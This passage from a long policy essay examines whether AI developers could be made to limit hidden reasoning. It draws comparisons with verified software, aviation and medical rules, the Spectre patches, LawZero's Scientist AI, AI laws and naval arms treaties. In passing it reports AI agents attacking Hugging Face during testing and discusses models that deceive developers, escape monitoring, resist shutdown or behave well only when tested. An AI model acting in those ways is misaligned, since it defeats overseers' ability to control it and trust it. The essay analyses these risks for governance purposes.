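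Holzmann also requires programmers to write code that a checking tool can verify. Every loop that is meant to end must have a fixed maximum number of iterations. If the tool can't prove the maximum, the loop breaks the rule, even if it always stops in practice. When a tool gives a false warning, the programmer has to rewrite the code until the warning disappears. JPL's developers were reluctant at first, but often came to think the rules made their code safer. JPL (2009) later included the bans on recursion and on dynamic memory allocation after start-up in its own standard for C.

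The Linux operating system applies a similar test automatically. A feature called eBPF lets people run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance. Before the kernel runs a program, a verifier traces the paths through it and rejects it unless the verifier can establish that it will finish and use only permitted memory. The verifier also rejects some safe programs that it can't analyse. Programmers put up with this because the usual alternative is to add unchecked code to the kernel, where one mistake can crash the machine.

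These restrictions make more work for programmers but rule out little of what software can do. A programmer can replace the recursive file lister with a loop and a fixed-size list of, say, 1,000 folders still to visit. Even a chess program that searches ahead can comply if its search has a maximum depth. A limit on hidden reasoning is the same kind of bound.

A ban on deliberation would fail Holzmann's test. An inspector who required proof that a network doesn't search would have to reject every large network, because nobody can prove that about one.

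### Aircraft, medical devices and loans

Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. It sorts software into five levels, from software whose failure wouldn't affect safety to software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. The standard doesn't prohibit particular programming techniques. Developers have to trace their code to written requirements, and the testing gets more demanding at each higher level.

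A neural network doesn't fit this procedure, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody wrote a requirement for each parameter. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), therefore wants evidence about the data, the training and how well the system performs within a declared range of conditions. A network that recognizes runways might be approved for daylight and light rain but have to hand over to the pilot in fog. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA's latest draft guidance treats these declared conditions as a substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements, and that it places artificial general intelligence outside what anyone can currently certify.

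EASA doesn't propose to forbid learned optimization, even though aviation might seem a natural market for AI that doesn't plan. Its draft, published in June 2026 and open for comment until August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present. It would also lower the required level of assurance by one step for some AI systems that clearly make flying safer overall, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. This could favour a more capable system over a restricted one. The guidance isn't binding, and EASA is still developing the rules that would follow from it.

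Medical regulators have restricted changes to AI devices. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the American market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't adapt after approval. A hospital therefore used the same system that the manufacturer had tested, but a locked device can't improve. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a compromise. The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

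Locking wouldn't prevent learned optimization, because a network that had learned to search during training would still search once locked. Locking only means that the test results still apply to the product.

Regulators also require less when someone can check a system's output. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools whose outputs a person fully verifies. This narrows the market for restricted AI, because a customer who can check each answer has less reason to care how the system produced it.

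In credit scoring, limiting the software helps loan applicants. American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing a loan. With a traditional scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for things like missed payments, the lender can read the reasons off the score. The law doesn't ban complex models, and some lenders use them with separate software that estimates the reasons. Scorecards remain practical partly because they are often nearly as accurate as complex models on this kind of data.

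| Software | Restriction | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft code under JPL's rules | No recursion, no new memory after start-up | A tool can calculate the most memory the program will need |
| eBPF programs | Only what the verifier can analyse | The kernel can run a stranger's code |
| Aircraft software | Code traced to requirements | A regulator can compare what was built with what was specified |
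| Locked medical AI | No change after approval | The original tests still apply |
| Credit scorecards | A simple sum of points | An applicant can dispute a specific reason |

Failures in most of these fields are expensive, and investigators can often trace them to a cause. A crashed probe has one owner, who wants to know which line of code was responsible. A regulator, an employer or the Linux verifier can also keep unchecked software out, so a supplier can't win business by ignoring the rules and offering more features. Most buyers of AI agents have no such gatekeeper, and they often can't tell whether a bad result came from the model, the instructions or bad luck.

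### A slowdown that nearly everyone accepted

In January 2018, computer owners around the world were told to install updates that could slow their machines. Researchers had found flaws, named Spectre and Meltdown, in processors from all the major manufacturers. Behrens (2022) explains in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* that the flaws arise from how processors save time. When a processor has to wait for data, it guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can trick the processor into reading a secret during a wrong guess, then work out the secret by measuring how quickly the processor retrieves other data.

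One early demonstration of an attack on speculative execution used an eBPF program. The verifier had correctly established that the program's instructions would never read forbidden memory, but the processor could still read it while guessing which instructions to run next. An inspector who measures a network's depth could be similarly misled if the model ran on a system that behaved differently from the design she had examined.

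The fixes slowed some kinds of work more than others. Behrens measured an overhead of more than 30% on older processors and under 3% on the newest in tests that made heavy use of the operating system. JavaScript, the code that runs inside web pages, lost about 20% of its speed on both, because even the newest processors were vulnerable to the relevant attacks. Microsoft initially reported single-digit slowdowns on recent Windows 10 computers and expected most people not to notice. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* reports that total processor use rose by less than 1% on average across the servers Datadog monitored.

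In a survey of 500 IT professionals reported by CIO Dive, about 70% of organizations had begun installing fixes by January 18, roughly two weeks after the Spectre and Meltdown flaws became public. Supercomputer operators cared most about speed, but Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, found that the fixes significantly slowed realistic scientific work and that the slowdowns were hard to avoid even on dedicated machines where security mattered less. TOP500, in *Vendors Scramble to Fix Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities*, suggested that isolated supercomputers might reasonably skip the fixes, but expected most operators to install them.

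People would accept only so much slowdown, however. In November 2018, Linux developers turned on an extra protection called STIBP by default. It slowed some benchmarks by up to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Preliminary STIBP Fixes Restore Linux 4.20 Performance*. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said it should be an option for "crazy people" willing to accept the slowdown, according to *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018). The developers removed it from the main stable versions two releases later and adopted a replacement that by default protects only the programs that need it.

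Some owners of older Intel processors also switched off the other protections to recover speed, using a single Linux setting described in *Is It Worthwhile Running Intel Alder Lake With mitigations=off?* (Larabel, 2021). There is no reliable count of how many did. Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) reports that Intel and the company behind Ubuntu, a version of Linux, later dropped one protection for computing on graphics chips and gained up to 20% in performance. They judged that fixes elsewhere in the system had made it largely redundant.

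Customers accepted these slowdowns because nearly all processors had the flaw. Those who objected couldn't buy an equivalent processor without it, and a few operating-system and browser makers could protect most users by changing the default settings. An attack could also expose another customer's data on a shared machine, so cloud companies couldn't leave the choice entirely to each customer.

AI developers might tolerate a restriction for similar reasons if it applied to every major developer at once. But a developer whose computing power grows fivefold a year would make up even the 30% overhead in about two months, far less than the 17 months estimated for a ban on deliberation.

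### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, started the best-known attempt to build AI for buyers who put reliability first. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which is meant to predict and explain events without having the goal of influencing them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for it on July 2.

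Scientist AI differs from today's language models in two main ways. First, it learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". If someone writes that an AI should resist being shut down, the system should try to explain why they wrote it, without adopting it as a goal. Second, training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, and never for the effects of its answers. A forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to predict a bank run, because the prediction would frighten depositors into causing one. LawZero designed the training to remove that incentive, and calls this property consequence invariance.

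According to the safety case, training under the stated conditions is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many separate questions. Nothing in the training encourages this, and inaccurate probabilities lower the predictor's score. LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

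That conclusion covers only part of the capability penalty. Customers pay agents to finish projects, and an accurate predictor doesn't finish anything by itself. LawZero leaves web searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds answers with too high an estimated risk. This separate code resembles hand-written search, and somebody else could also build a scaffold around the predictor that plans toward a harmful goal. LawZero says its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

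It is uncertain whether Scientist AI would comply with a ban on deliberation. Finding the hypothesis that best explains the evidence may require search, so the network could be a mesa-optimizer whose objective is accuracy. LawZero is trying to prevent hidden goals about the world, which are closer to the original worry than search is. An inspector could check that the training followed LawZero's method, but would then be relying on the assumptions in the proof. LawZero proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

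The most promising market for LawZero's predictor may be companies that need a guardrail for their AI agents. LawZero wants the predictor to estimate the risk that an agent's next action would cause harm, and to block the action if that risk is too high. The predictor would have to interpret the agents' actions correctly but wouldn't have to outperform the agents, and demand for it would grow as they spread. Critics doubt that the method will work as well in practice as on paper, and worry that it will arrive too late because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had about 30 employees in early 2026.

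### Paying for safety only where it matters

A safe system could be far too expensive for general use and still be affordable for a few dangerous tasks. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that the usual objection to costly safety measures assumes that a company would apply them to everything. If it used them only for the riskiest work, the average cost could stay low:

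rise in total cost = q × (k − 1)

Here q is the share of the work that goes to the safe system and k is how many times as much that system costs. If 1% of tasks (q = 0.01) use a system that costs ten times as much (k = 10), the total cost is 0.99 + (0.01 × 10) = 1.09 times the original, a rise of 9%.

| Share of work on the safe system | Cost compared with the ordinary system | Rise in total cost |
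|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 times | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 9.9% |
| 1% | 100 times | 99% |
| 10% | 10 times | 90% |

Web browsers already make a similar trade-off, using more memory to improve security. Google's Chrome defends against Spectre by running different websites in separate processes. On desktop computers it isolates every site, and TechRadar's *Google Chrome adds new Spectre fix, but uses more RAM in return* reports that this takes 10–13% more memory. Phones have less memory to spare, so the Android version isolates only sites where the user logs in with a password, such as banks, according to the Chromium Blog. That reduced the overhead to about 3–5%, according to gHacks' *Google improves Site Isolation in Chrome 77, adds it to Android*, and Google switched the feature on for 99% of users whose phones had enough memory.

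The calculation is right, but q has to be a share of cost, not of tasks. Suppose the riskiest 1% of tasks are long projects that use 20% of a company's computation. Moving them to a system that costs ten times as much would raise its total computing cost by 180%. The formula also assumes that the safe system can do the work, which is reasonable if the extra money pays for more monitoring or repeated checks. But under a ban on deliberation, a model might fail at a month-long project however much the company spent, and the most dangerous tasks may well be long ones.

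Companies also have to know which tasks are dangerous. Chrome can use the password box as a clue, but a request to an AI agent has no equivalent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one task in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless tasks. About 1.1% of tasks then go to the safe system, and if it costs ten times as much, total cost rises by 10%. If catching 99% of the dangerous tasks means flagging 10% of the harmless ones, total cost rises by 91%. A more cautious filter could therefore quickly use up the savings.

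*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests getting around this by arranging work so that the dangerous part is small and easy to recognize. A company protects its bank account by giving access to a few trusted people and making everyone else submit requests, rather than by predicting which employee will misuse it. It could likewise let only an expensive, well-tested system change a production database, while ordinary agents prepare the changes. This seems the most practical version of the idea, because the company only has to decide what each system can access.

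Gooen's plan works less well if the danger comes from the model itself. A model that secretly pursued its own objective could look for an opportunity during any task. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September was doing an information-search test, a task few people would have reserved for a special system. Gooen concedes that the plan would fail if risk is spread widely across tasks, but doubts that it is.

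A market for safe systems does not by itself restrain the companies building unrestricted ones. Even if every hospital and airline bought restricted AI, frontier developers could still sell agents to everyone else and use them for their own research. Some of the worst risks arise before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during testing.

Gooen suggests that governments could reserve the most sensitive decisions in AI development for a few approved systems. This would bring restricted AI into the frontier companies. But those companies now largely choose their own research tools, and a company that used a slower or weaker system for its most important work would fall behind any rival that didn't.

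## National law and agreements among companies

A rule that bound every frontier company would remove the advantage of using an unrestricted system. Within one country, a legislature could pass such a rule, or the companies could agree to one. No law or pact in force today limits how a model reasons. Existing ones call for companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. One American bill would ban certain model abilities, though Congress seems unlikely to pass it.

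### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

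- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start".

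Gan expects the accord not to slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop models. It doesn't limit design either, so a signatory could train a model that reasons for thousands of hidden steps, as long as the company monitored the result. The most useful part for a future restriction may be the promise to meet regularly and set safety standards, which could include a cap on opaque serial depth.

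The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports a June 2 executive order. The government kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on September 9 to publish it. Because its terms are secret, the review gives companies little assurance about their rivals when they decide whether to restrict their own designs.

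The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, so a design restriction attached to the Paris Call would leave out two of the largest American developers.

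### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating a model's internal design. Developers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the main design choices, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

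The Act's code of practice lists long-horizon planning among the abilities that developers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk, but neither the code nor the Act forbids it. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In principle, the Commission could use these powers against a model with extensive latent reasoning if it showed that the design created such a risk.

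California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The law doesn't specify what design rules a framework should contain. But if a company put a depth limit in its framework, California could fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The company could later remove the limit, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

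New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought its duties close to those in California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it does about internal design |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing, beyond monitoring the finished model |
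| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries, voluntarily | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Makes them document it |
| California | Developers of the largest models | Enforces limits a company sets for itself, until it revises them |
| New York, from 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as California |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the US Senate, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and require developers to hand over code, training data, parameters and architecture on request, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. Inspectors could calculate a model's depth from this material, but the bill doesn't set a maximum depth.

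### A bill that would ban abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

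Developers would also have to stop work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public release. An inspector could apply a depth limit at the planning stage, when the design is easiest to change.

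Sanders's bill comes closest to banning learned optimization in its rules on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even inside a company. Reason and Roll Call together identify five. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Common Dreams says the bill would prohibit.

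| Trait | How someone could test for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Give the model research tasks, and compare teams with and without it | How much automation counts, and how fast is "greatly" |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Let it attack a simulated network | How well defended the network should be |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine | How much extra help counts |
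| Deceiving humans | Put it where lying would pay | Whether bluffing at poker counts, or only deception for a goal of its own |
| Modifying its own functions | Check what the system can write to or retrain | Whether saving notes or editing its own tools counts |
| Subverting shutdown | Order a shutdown during a task | Whether failing to stop is a fault or a choice |

The hacking and weapons traits are the easiest to test, because an evaluator can measure what the model or its user achieves. The research trait is testable too, once someone sets a threshold. Deception and resisting shutdown depend more on what the model is trying to do. If a model keeps working after a shutdown order, an inspector can't yet reliably tell whether it misread the order or planned around it. Self-modification depends on how much autonomy the system has, and an agent that can start a training job might qualify even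 if its parameters stay fixed while it runs.

The second definition of superintelligence relies directly on planning. Nobody can test whether a system could destroy humanity, so an inspector would have to infer that ability from smaller ones.

The bill's six traits do not include learned optimization. The bill would forbid a network that could hack, even if it ran entirely on heuristics. It would permit a network that searched for ways to achieve a harmful goal but was too weak to achieve anything. If a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, a prosecutor might argue that learned planning also "could lead to" superintelligence.

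The ban described in an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also have covered systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach human-level abilities. Under such wording, a developer that restricted a model by leaving out reasoning training might be liable for selling it if 1,000 examples and $14 of computing could restore much of the missing ability.

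Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. This seems correct based on the wording Reason quotes, and the sponsors' press release supports it. The release says that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are traits listed in the bill. Reason's claim is in some tension with Casar's assurance in Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI. Reason also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Stan puts the maximum at 20 years in prison.

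Other critics object to the scale of the ban. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that it would give up medical, scientific and productivity gains. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent, unilateral ban, though he wants an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years.

The sponsors argue that letting AI companies continue is irresponsible because the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of their technology. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

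Casar has since argued for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He pointed to the larger bill as a model for how this would work, but that bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need a measurable threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI used in research. The estimate shows that measurement is possible and that a leading developer might already exceed any strict threshold.

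### Computation, outcomes and designs

A legislature could restrict learned optimization by limiting the computation used in training, requiring certain test results, or prohibiting certain designs. As AI methods improve, some of these rules would become outdated faster than others.

A threshold on training computation is easy to write and fairly easy to check, but it weakens as training gets more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many two years later and fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. Progress has probably been faster since 2024. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold to keep up, but each reduction subjects smaller companies and universities to the rule.

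A computation threshold is also the easiest of these rules to evade. Restoring deliberation in s1 took seven chip-hours. That is about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. New York's first version of the RAISE Act partly addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but most of the published examples cost far less.

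Sanders has also proposed a broader limit on inputs. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards. The moratorium would slow American developers whatever designs they used, so it wouldn't put a company that restricted its models at a disadvantage to its American rivals. But it wouldn't give developers a reason to choose a safer design.

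Rules that require outcomes hold up better against new methods, because they apply however the developer built or trained the model. A developer can still evade them by training on similar tests, so that the model passes without meeting the test's purpose. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and a forbidden ability may appear only after a customer adds tools or further training.

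Bans on particular designs vary more in how easily developers can get around them. Banning a list of training methods gives developers a reason to invent one that isn't on the list. Similarly, the 1994 US federal ban on assault weapons covered some rifles by name and others by features such as a bayonet mount, so gunmakers removed enough features to comply and kept selling much the same rifles. A cap on opaque serial depth is harder to get around, because any method of hidden reasoning in a single model uses depth. The cap would stay enforceable as training improved, but it would protect less, since models are learning to do more within the same depth.

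A workable law to limit hidden reasoning might therefore use computation to decide which developers it covers, a depth cap to restrict what they build, and outcome tests to catch models that reason too much within the cap. A ban on deliberation would still have to rely on rules about training, which have loopholes.

Unlike a promise by a country's own companies, national law can cover foreign sellers. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese developers that offer models there. A European depth cap that also covered foreign developers would protect compliant developers from competition with deeper models within Europe, but European businesses would still compete with firms elsewhere that used those models.

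### When rivals agree to sell less

If the six signatories of the White House accord agreed on a maximum depth, they would risk breaking antitrust law, because section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They usually judge technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and they might judge a depth cap the same way. But the cap would keep better or cheaper products off the market, and customers who sued successfully could recover three times their losses.

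Safety is not a dependable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreed cap on the grounds that competition is dangerous.

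The European Commission has punished competitors for agreeing to limit technical performance. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The comparison with a depth cap is imperfect, because the carmakers' agreement withheld a public benefit and a depth cap would be meant to provide one.

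A president's approval doesn't solve the problem. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and gone along with it. Companies do have some safer options:

- **Asking for a law.** Competitors may lobby together for regulation, even if it would limit competition.
- **A Defense Production Act agreement.** The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence. If the attorney general finds that no less restrictive agreement would do, companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims.
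- **State supervision.** A state can replace competition with regulation, if it clearly adopts that policy and actively supervises the companies.
- **Advance review.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing.
- **Registered cooperation.** A 1993 law reduces damages for joint research and production ventures that notify the government. It doesn't make an unlawful cap lawful.

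EU law has a general exemption for agreements that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition. A depth cap might qualify, but the companies would have to show that consumers gained from it.

Asking for a law seems the most promising route, since a law would also bind companies that refused to join a pact. In the meantime, each developer could publish its depth through an outside evaluator and decide alone how to respond to the others' figures. This carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a maximum, but it gives each company less assurance that its rivals will limit theirs.

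### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has also acted against an AI company's restrictions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such limits, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts. The National (2026) noted the contrast with the White House's general commitment to deregulation.

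The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one and upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

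The penalty hasn't crippled Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu. But a smaller developer that relied on government contracts might not risk the same penalty. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. An administration with that view is unlikely to make every American developer accept a large loss of capability, and may not welcome a developer that accepts one voluntarily.

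The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, while restrictions on learned optimization are about how a developer builds it. Capping a network's depth gives the developer no influence over a customer who already has the parameters, so the argument that won on appeal wouldn't easily apply to a depth cap. But a cap that keeps reasoning readable protects people only if somebody reads that reasoning, and the argument might apply to such monitoring. A developer that read a military customer's chains of thought and could halt the model would have the kind of influence the Pentagon objected to.

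## Agreements between states

American law can't stop Chinese developers from building unrestricted models and selling them outside the United States. To remove that advantage, the United States and China would have to accept the same capability penalty, and each would want proof that the other was bearing it. Governments have tried to make similar agreements on weapons for more than a century and have mostly failed.

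### Why arms control is rare

Two countries that end an arms race evenly matched could have saved the money by not starting. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to an agreement is that inspectors would see more than whether a country is complying. They find the usual explanation, that each country fears the other would cheat, incomplete because a country can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

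For example, UN inspectors in the 1990s couldn't rule out hidden weapons in Saddam Hussein's palaces without learning about his personal security, and the United States was trying to get him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country can be trusted not to start a secret programme if

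(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success and k is the programme's cost. This version leaves out the discount on future gains. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If λ is 5%, a 16% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If λ is 15%, the chance of detection has to be 76%, so the other side has to monitor more closely when a programme is likely to succeed sooner.

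The agreement also has to be safe for the country under inspection. That country won't let inspectors in if they would learn so much that the inspectors' government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access reveals enough to verify compliance while remaining safe for the inspected country.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this problem is worse for some technologies. Limits are hardest to agree on when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is common in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places, and most of what they see has nothing to do with the agreement. In the 1920s, governments agreed to limit battleships, which were easy to tell from merchant ships, but not aircraft, which came from factories that could build both airliners and bombers.

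A ban on deliberation would be closer to the aircraft case, and probably worse. A network that has learned to search can have the same code and size as one that hasn't, run on the same chips, and differ only in the values of its parameters. Companies and armies also use the same models. Coe and Vaynman's most hopeful result is that a deal is always possible if inspection gives away no military advantage. That result assumes that enough access would reveal any cheating, but even unlimited access wouldn't guarantee this under a ban on deliberation.

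A cap on opaque serial depth is more promising, but to calculate that depth, an inspector would need code that contains some of a developer's most valuable secrets. American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The two sides settled on a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

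Two governments could likewise load a network's code onto a sealed computer that both had examined and have it report only whether the network was deeper than the cap. They would still need a way to prove that the code belonged to the model the developer was training.

### A performance cap on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good example of rivals agreeing to limit performance. Britain, the United States and Japan were starting shipbuilding programmes that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the countries mostly stopped building them for ten years.

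The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so naval attachés, spies and newspapers could count them. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Spies couldn't measure a ship's exact weight, but governments thought a small excess wouldn't matter much.

The countries got around the limits in several ways:

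- **Building something else.** The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the total, so navies built many cruisers of exactly that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited British, American and Japanese cruisers too.
- **Lying about weight.** Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed well over 11,000 tons. Britain confirmed the excess only when one of them needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.
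- **Preparing to break out.** Japan built four cruisers with 6-inch guns, which the London treaty allowed, but designed them to take 8-inch guns. It made the switch after the treaties had lapsed.

The third method is the most worrying for AI. A developer could comply with a ban on deliberation while keeping a dataset of written reasoning ready, and restoring the ability would take far less time than refitting a cruiser.

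The system ended because Japan withdrew, not because of cheating. Many Japanese officers had always resented being limited to 60% of the British and American tonnage, and they gained influence after Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato* behind huge screens. It was a battleship of over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. American intelligence underestimated the ship for years, so spies were better at counting ships than at judging their performance.

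The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleship building for about 14 years, much longer than any AI company has kept an expensive promise. But battleships are slow to build and easy to see, and the treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, which gave rivals time to respond. A developer can retrain a model in months, so rivals might have much less time to respond if a state left an agreement on AI.

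### A prohibition without inspectors

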